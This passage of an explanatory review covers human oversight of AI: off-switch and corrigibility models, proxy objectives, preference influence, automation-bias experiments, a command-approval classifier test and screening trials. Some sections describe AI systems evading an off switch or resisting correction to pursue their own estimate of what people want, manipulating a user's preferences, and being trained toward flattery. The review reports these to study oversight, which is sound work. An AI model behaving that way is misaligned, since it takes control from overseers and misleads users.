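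Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study repeated decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and at the same time a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can correct the proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

Their first theorem covers games in which one shared function, called a potential, measures whatever either player gains by changing strategy. Under a further assumption about the burden of asking, if an agent benefits from acting alone more often, the change cannot harm the person. The second theorem gives both players the same reward, which includes penalties for safety violations, asking and overseeing. Among the safe pairs of strategies, there is then one that uses the least oversight and from which neither player can do better by switching alone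 to another safe strategy.

In a simple grid world, the agent's original route ran through lava that the researchers had added after training. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the task and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask the overseer near the lava, the overseer learned to intervene there, and the agent finished its task without a violation. In the main test, one language model acted as the agent and another as the human, on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations, but no people took part, so the test didn't measure whether a human supervisor would learn to look at the right moments.

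Overman and Bayati present their conditions as a specification for designers to meet, and do not claim that the conditions hold naturally. The second theorem protects people only from harms that a designer has thought to penalise. Nobody in the game can stop an agent that chooses not to ask, because Overman and Bayati designed the game to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

### Off switches for faulty machines

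People want an off switch mainly in case a machine's design is flawed, and the flaw may be in how the machine represents its uncertainty about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the machine's incentive to obey can then disappear. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. "Incorrigible" means resistant to correction.

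In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case applies. One machine in ten has a plus sign where its programmers meant to put a minus, so it values the risky plan at 54 when the plan's true value is −50. This faulty machine rates the risky plan above the safe one in both cases, so no advice from the person can change its choice. It causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the person is better off not using the machine.

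Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore does not help, because the faulty machine calculates a loss of 54 from obeying. If engineers wire the switch so that the machine must obey, the person can order the safe plan and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the machine can get around the switch, the expected loss returns.

Carey then tries to remove the machine's incentive to avoid the off switch by rewarding it for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a machine that is working correctly shuts itself down. If the reward equals what the machine would otherwise have received, the method works when bypassing the switch carries a small penalty, but fails when bypassing it brings a small gain.

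He also considers a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and gains independence only if it predicted the person's instructions well. A machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one could pass this test perfectly and then perform the bad one forever.

Wrong probabilities do similar damage. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 20 per cent of the time. The robot values waiting at 7.4 and acting at 8.5, so it acts. Acting loses 2 on average, whereas waiting would have gained 3.2.

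Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct. They and Carey therefore agree on what the theorem requires but disagree about whether designers can supply it. Carey argues that designers would have to get the objective, the probabilities and the machine's categories of action right, with no serious bugs. He has the stronger case, since a switch that works only when the rest of the design is sound is of little use in an emergency. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, inside a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a design was feasible but did not produce one.

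### A machine that has finished learning

Even a machine without bugs may stop deferring to humans once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's group at Berkeley.

A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to resist being switched off if it expects to learn more later. Suppose people reach for the off switch, and the machine concludes that one of two objectives must be right, each with a probability of one half. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right objective themselves and achieve 6 out of a possible 10. If it carries on with a compromise between the two, it will achieve 4, so shutting down is the better of these options. But if it evades the switch and studies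 people until it knows which objective is right, it will then achieve 9. The off-switch game excludes this third option by making the person's decision the only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged.

One reply is that a machine which has learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. Arbital largely accepts this, but points out that nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which a machine would reliably learn the right values. A machine with the wrong starting point could learn all it can and still be wrong. If some uncertainty remains that no observation can resolve, the machine averages over the possibilities and behaves as though its objective were fixed. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is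 unsure only about the colour. It would accept correction about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

Watching people may not reveal what they want either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what a machine can infer from an action that suits more than one goal. Suppose a caseworker approves a valid claim. If her goal is to help eligible people, approval is the only right choice, but if she only wants to clear her queue, a quick refusal would work equally well. A machine that starts with even odds on the two goals can raise the probability of the first only to two thirds after seeing the approval. Seeing more approvals would raise it further, but if the same action were always best for both goals, no number of observations could distinguish them.

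These objections are a reason to ensure that people can stop and change a machine regardless of its own estimate of what they want, but they don't refute the off-switch theorem.

### Why an incomplete objective eventually does harm

A machine that accepts correction may need it repeatedly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is better but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the machine's target, or proxy objective, which the machine then maximizes.

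Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Each of these gets a score, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

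The table shows how such a system changes from an illustrative starting point, assuming that no score can fall below zero and that the machine takes equally from the two attributes it ignores.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

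The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this reversal by each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility people gain from it per unit of resources. At the start, revenue is so low that it yields seven times as much utility per unit as well-being does, so shifting resources to revenue helps. The sensitivities are equal at the halfway point. After that, the machine keeps moving resources from where they do more good to where they do less.

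They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. The harm can exceed any limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if at least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer left out and whatever method the machine uses.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the machine optimises without limit and that everything people value competes for the same resources. A tool that drafts benefit rulings optimises far less intensely, and some of what its designers left out of its objective may improve along with its target. The theorem also does not specify when the outcome for people stops improving and starts to get worse. Researchers have since measured a similar rise and fall in AI systems they trained against reward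 models, which learn from human judgements to score an AI's outputs.

### Correcting the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because a machine could wreck well-being between checks for a tiny gain in revenue. The best strategy against the worst possible machine is to switch it off immediately.

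The guarantee holds only if the machine is efficient, meaning it takes resources from the attributes missing from the proxy only when it uses them to increase the proxy. The person should build the proxy from the attributes to which her utility is currently most sensitive. Small increases in the proxy then also increase her true utility, but only near the current state of the world. She must return before the machine moves too far from that state, so a machine that works twice as fast needs checks twice as often. In the recommender example, she would stop the machine at the halfway point and keep all 20 units of utility.

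She could instead require the machine to leave every missing attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. In theory, combining this restriction with regular updates would lead to the best achievable outcome.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for supervising a system as a whole, and it ties how often supervision is needed to how fast the system changes things. But it relies on a supervisor who can see every attribute in the model, including well-being, which the designers left out of the objective because it was so hard to measure. A real office would need other ways to notice the decline, such as interviews with claimants. The machine must also let the supervisor change its objective, which is the problem that the off-switch game was meant to solve.

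### Values that change

All of these models assume that what the person wants stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one.

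The choice is harder when the AI can change what a person wants. In one model, a person's state of mind determines how she values each outcome, and the AI's actions can alter that state. For example, Bob at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him some scores −100. Exposure makes him like them, so each later showing scores +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment comes out ahead after three showings, so it changes his preference.

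Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Any influence pays if she finally approves |
| The person at the start | Her early views become locked in |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and harmful influence can still pay |
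| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of her values unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with an AI that looks only one step ahead | Influence that pays immediately remains, and the AI is less capable |
| One version that the designers choose | The designers must decide which version is right |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

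Following a person's original wishes can fail badly, even though it looks like the safe choice. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Choosing how far ahead an AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion, but the AI can still use clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses trust only later. With a long horizon, the AI takes that loss of trust into account but also has time to benefit from persuasion. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of mind, that an AI with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the original one ever could.

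Current training methods already use one of these answers, usually implicitly. When people compare finished responses from a language model, their verdicts resemble the judgement of the person at the end. Training on those verdicts can therefore reward flattery or hiding information, if either wins approval.

This weakens the case for correction through regular updates. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them when asked again what he wants, and a system retrained on his answer will supply them. Baum and Laux's clinician would have the same difficulty supervising her alarm software, because she judges it partly by standards she absorbed from it.

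The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that Bob dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers would be the same, but many people would welcome the influence. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each answer can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. A system has had less chance to shape the standards of people who don't use it, so an organisation can get some protection by having them judge it, though they would still have to decide which version of Alice to obey.

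## Controlled experiments on people who check machines

Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on how many of the machine's errors people catch, and experiments can measure this. The experimenter plants the errors, so she knows how many a reviewer missed, which an office cannot learn from its log of corrections. But she usually has to work with students or paid testers, who lose nothing if they miss an error.

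### Watching for rare signals

This research began during the Second World War. British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed the blips that marked German submarines. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a book on tank crews, describes his Clock Test, a simulated radar display that people watched for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Many later studies found the same pattern, with the decline usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

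People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. Their detection rate drops further when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Someone who reviews the output of an accurate AI faces both conditions, because errors are rare and a lot of correct work goes past quickly.

The decline often comes from a growing reluctance to report signals and has little to do with eyesight or alertness. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a watcher's ability to tell a signal from background (her sensitivity) and her readiness to report one (her criterion). In many of the experiments that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, sensitivity held steady while people adopted a stricter criterion, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Their false alarms fell along with their correct detections. Sensitivity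 seems to drop only in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are faint or events come fast.

A referee tired from reading drafts all afternoon may reject fewer bad ones, which would lower her detection rate, and fewer good ones, which would lower her false override rate. Her review could therefore become more or less valuable.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on the vigilance studies to argue that automation leaves people with work they cannot do well. The paper reports no experiment of its own. She was writing mainly about process plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

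Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. One of these is taking over from the automation, usually when there is a fault. This requires more skill than normal operation, but the skills fade without practice. Operators in Bainbridge's day had run their plants by hand before automation, and she worried that later generations would lack that experience.

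If nobody can monitor a quiet display for long, the designer must add an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer can also apply fully specified rules faster than a person can, and to more factors at once, so no one can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

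Bainbridge overstates how much attention declines. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, but a 10 per cent fall in accuracy is a much smaller decline than that. In some later experiments with very complex displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. Her point about checking in real time also depends on the task. A referee with a day to spare can look up whether a cited law exists, however quickly the software produced the citation.

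Bainbridge's argument about skill has held up better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that a supervisor without skill would not know what to look for and would be useless if required to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

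In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task, automated it with an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules), and then had the system fail. They measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and where it is heading. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from changing from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

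Other laboratory studies support this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who no longer controlled a system reacted to problems more slowly and less accurately. It also cites Carmody and Gluckman, who found that high levels of automation greatly reduced people's understanding in complex tasks. Such results led researchers to look for arrangements between full manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several of these arrangements on a simulated control task.

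Slower decisions after a failure matter most to someone with little time to step in, such as a driver who has only seconds to work out what the car is doing. They would matter less to a referee who has three days to stop a draft ruling and can reread the file. Her greater risk is accepting a wrong answer that she has plenty of time to check.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias, in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that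 the gauges and map always were, so they had everything they needed to catch the aid's errors.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid did not announce six that needed a response, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is called an omission error, and following a wrong instruction a commission error. The table below is derived from the average scores in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The unaided score in the third row is the total minus the other two.

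| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

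With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed, so their total score still improved. But if a mistake on those twelve events had been twice as serious as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. The average doesn't show this difference between ordinary events and failures, which is the information a safety engineer most needs.

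The students who used the aid estimated on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events, but it announced 94 per cent, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the result. They thought it missed nearly one event in five and still didn't look for the ones it missed. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task.

Professionals made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a trial in which airline pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Researchers reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the main warning system. When that system gave a false fire warning, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. The same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire,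 and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

People are more influenced by an aid when the task is hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with and without automated cues. They sought help from the aid more often in difficult trials, and wrong cues made them less efficient than correct cues did. A reviewer may therefore rely on a machine most in the cases she is least able to judge herself.

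### What happens on average

The result of a single experiment may not hold for other tasks, so researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

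They used a measure called Hedges' g to compare results on different scales, such as accuracy on X-rays and the quality of an essay. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means people with AI average 76.4.

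That 0.64 was the average advantage of people with AI over people alone. But on the measures studied, the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show that both results can be true at once. The tasks drew participants from the same pool and used the same screen layout, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

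| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but four points less accurate than the AI on its own. Advocates of AI assistance and of full automation could therefore both cite this experiment correctly.

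The same numbers put limits on how well people reviewed the AI's answers. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong, and people working with it got 31 wrong. If they corrected nine of the AI's mistakes, they must also have changed 13 of its right answers to wrong ones. With the birds, the AI alone also got 27 wrong, but people working with it got only ten wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes.

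Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Across all the studies, people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the referee does in Nevada's appeals office. If the same pattern held there, her review would add most while she was still better than the software.

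The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero.

### The newer results with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new papers appear. On October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

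The second figure comes from far less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI on its own. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the figure shrank to −0.20 but remained clearly negative. The two averages describe different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how far AI alone beats people alone.

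The first figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. However, a standard test for missing studies found none. The AI agents could also have misread papers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

One of the encouraging findings from 2024 looks weaker in the new data. In experiments that also measured the AI alone, people using generative AI clearly did better than people alone when the AI was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger. In the latter case, people using AI did not clearly beat the better of the two working alone, so the bird experiment may be a poor guide to generative AI. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

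These averages don't show whether a human check is a useful safeguard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three standards for effective oversight, each harder to meet than the last. The person can take over when the AI fails, can detect and correct its errors, or can work with it to outperform either alone. The meta-analyses test the third. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she adds, but g gives no extra weight to disastrous errors. To test a check meant to stop disasters, an experimenter has to plant something dangerous and see whether reviewers stop it.

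### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic ran such an experiment on Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. The agent runs commands on a computer, some of which can delete files or send private data elsewhere. In manual mode, the user is in the loop and approves commands before they run. In auto mode, a separate automated check, called a classifier, allows safe commands and blocks risky ones.

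Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval of commands with a classifier's judgement. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were under evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

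People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one succeeded where the other failed, so we can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check on every command, after the classifier, would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers stopped six, or about 5 per cent, well below their rate on the whole set. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise, though the numbers are small.

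People stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. If the timing was random, fatigue or habit is the natural explanation.

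There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database. Developers might look harder at a command that threatens their own work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

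The lack of a false-alarm rate is a more serious gap. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent on this test and be useless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it would block 89 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones. Whether developers would accept that depends on how easily the agent finds another way to do the job. Anthropic says it usually finds one.

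The human result also needs a figure for how often testers rejected safe commands. A tester who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have stopped about 14 per cent of the dangerous commands without reading any of them. Without the figure for safe commands, nobody can tell whether the testers were distinguishing dangerous commands at all, or whether the late decline came from worse judgement or a growing habit of approving everything. The vigilance experiments make a growing habit of approval plausible. Ordinary users' approval of about 97 per cent of prompts doesn't show which explanation is right, because most commands are safe.

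The testers' indifference still does not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that clicking through prompts is weak protection, even against an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence that the classifier is the better safeguard overall. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible if a person who sees a few important requests reads them more carefully than one who has just approved fifty routine ones.

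### Warnings, orders and a second pair of eyes

The obvious remedy is to tell people to check, and Skitka tested this with 144 students on the same flight task. One group was told it could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second was told it must. A third group was also told about the errors people tend to make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. Some students worked alone and others in pairs.

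Only the explanation of the errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify and 3.84 for those who only knew they could. Even the best group followed 43 per cent of them. Neither the on-screen reminder nor the second person had any effect. Students also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, and none of the measures reduced that number.

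The result for pairs is discouraging, because organisations often respond to a failed check by adding another checker. But the second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve while watching for events. The experiment shows that a busy second checker adds little, but one with no other work might add more.

Another common proposal is to make people answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to answer for their performance, and this did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This comparison came after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The study gives employers little reason to expect that requiring reviewers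 to sign their decisions will make them more careful.

### Explanations and independent judgement

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither an AI's explanations nor a display of its confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, though many designers hope explanations will help people notice when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay both features less attention. In the newer data on generative AI, however, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002).

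The type of AI could account for the change, since a language model can give its reasons in ordinary prose. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that use explanations may differ in other ways. The outcome also measures overall performance, which an explanation could raise by making people accept more of the AI's right answers, without helping them reject its wrong ones.

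Asking reviewers to form a judgement before they see the machine's has more direct appeal. The students who flew without an aid looked at the gauges themselves and noticed 97 per cent of the events that the aid would have missed. Similarly, a referee who notes her own view of an appeal before opening the draft would have to read the evidence herself. The flight experiments did not test this rule, though, and one likely drawback is that a first judgement is useful only if the reviewer is good at the task. People alone were right about hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time.

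The other drawback is the extra work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer's help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An office that asks for two full judgements on every case also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

A forced delay before the "approve" button becomes active would take less effort, but it helps only if the reviewer learns something during the wait, which the delay can't guarantee. Bainbridge described operators who copied down readings without taking them in, so rules that require the outward signs of attention may not make people pay attention.

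### Planted errors and divided work

The vigilance experiments suggest a different remedy, making errors more common, because people are better at detecting signals when signals are frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. An office could plant known errors among the drafts a referee reviews and tell her afterwards which ones she missed.

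Bainbridge warned that if a plant deliberately made its computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of this distrust if reviewers know that the office, not the software, put them there. They may still make reviewers quicker to reject everything, so an office would also have to track false overrides. Planting errors has a practical advantage over the other remedies because it also measures the detection rate. Anthropic's test did this by changing the text of one prompt, without letting anything dangerous run, and a company could repeat it on its own staff.

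Another approach is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In most experiments, both make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two answers. Software could instead check legal citations, for instance, while the referee judges whether a witness is believable. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain over the better partner (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results on both standards where people and AI divided the work. They caution that this is an association, which new experiments would have to confirm.

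Reviewers' preferences matter too, since people tend to work around a procedure they dislike. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. This was not a controlled experiment. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

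They were happier when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong, or concentrated on borderline grades. Both habits resemble the targeted review that the cost calculations favour. But some also liked to choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are unlikely to be the ones that most need checking.

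## Trials and natural experiments in hospitals, courts and welfare offices

A radiologist who overlooks a tumour puts a patient's life at risk, unlike a participant in a laboratory experiment. To study people whose mistakes have such consequences, researchers can randomly assign real cases to different procedures, or look for an accident, such as a software fault, that gave some staff bad advice. Nobody planted the errors in these studies, so researchers usually have to infer how many of them people caught.

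### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Sweden's public breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a procedure in which software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

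A radiologist therefore stayed in the loop for every scan, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would also read it. The researchers tested this form of targeted review, which the cost calculations support, in a trial of 105,934 women, randomly assigning half to standard reading.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the latest results, on interval cancers, in January 2026. These cancers are found between a clear screening and the next appointment, so they are the best available sign of what a screening missed, although some start to grow only afterwards. The table combines interval cancer rates from HealthDay (2026), accuracy figures from the medical reference service epocrates, and detection rates from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

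| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With about 53,000 women in each group, the interval cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed, as intended, that the AI procedure was not worse than two readers by more than a fixed margin, but it did not show that the procedure prevents interval cancers.

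The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, in which case finding them raised sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

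The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, only about one scan in eight had a second reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which clinics recalled 2.2 per cent of women in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both.

The trial changed both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also had no group in which software worked alone, so it can't justify removing the last radiologist.

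The result also comes from one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version of a screening model gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had caught, and a newer version to 93.5 per cent. Both gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which had yet to appear. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these would have gone to a single reader. An upgrade also changes which scans get a second reading, so a clinic can't assume that the trial's results still hold after one.

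### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

MASAI's radiologists still had to find cancers themselves, and a clinic that relies on one reader needs her to stay good at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a worrying result from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

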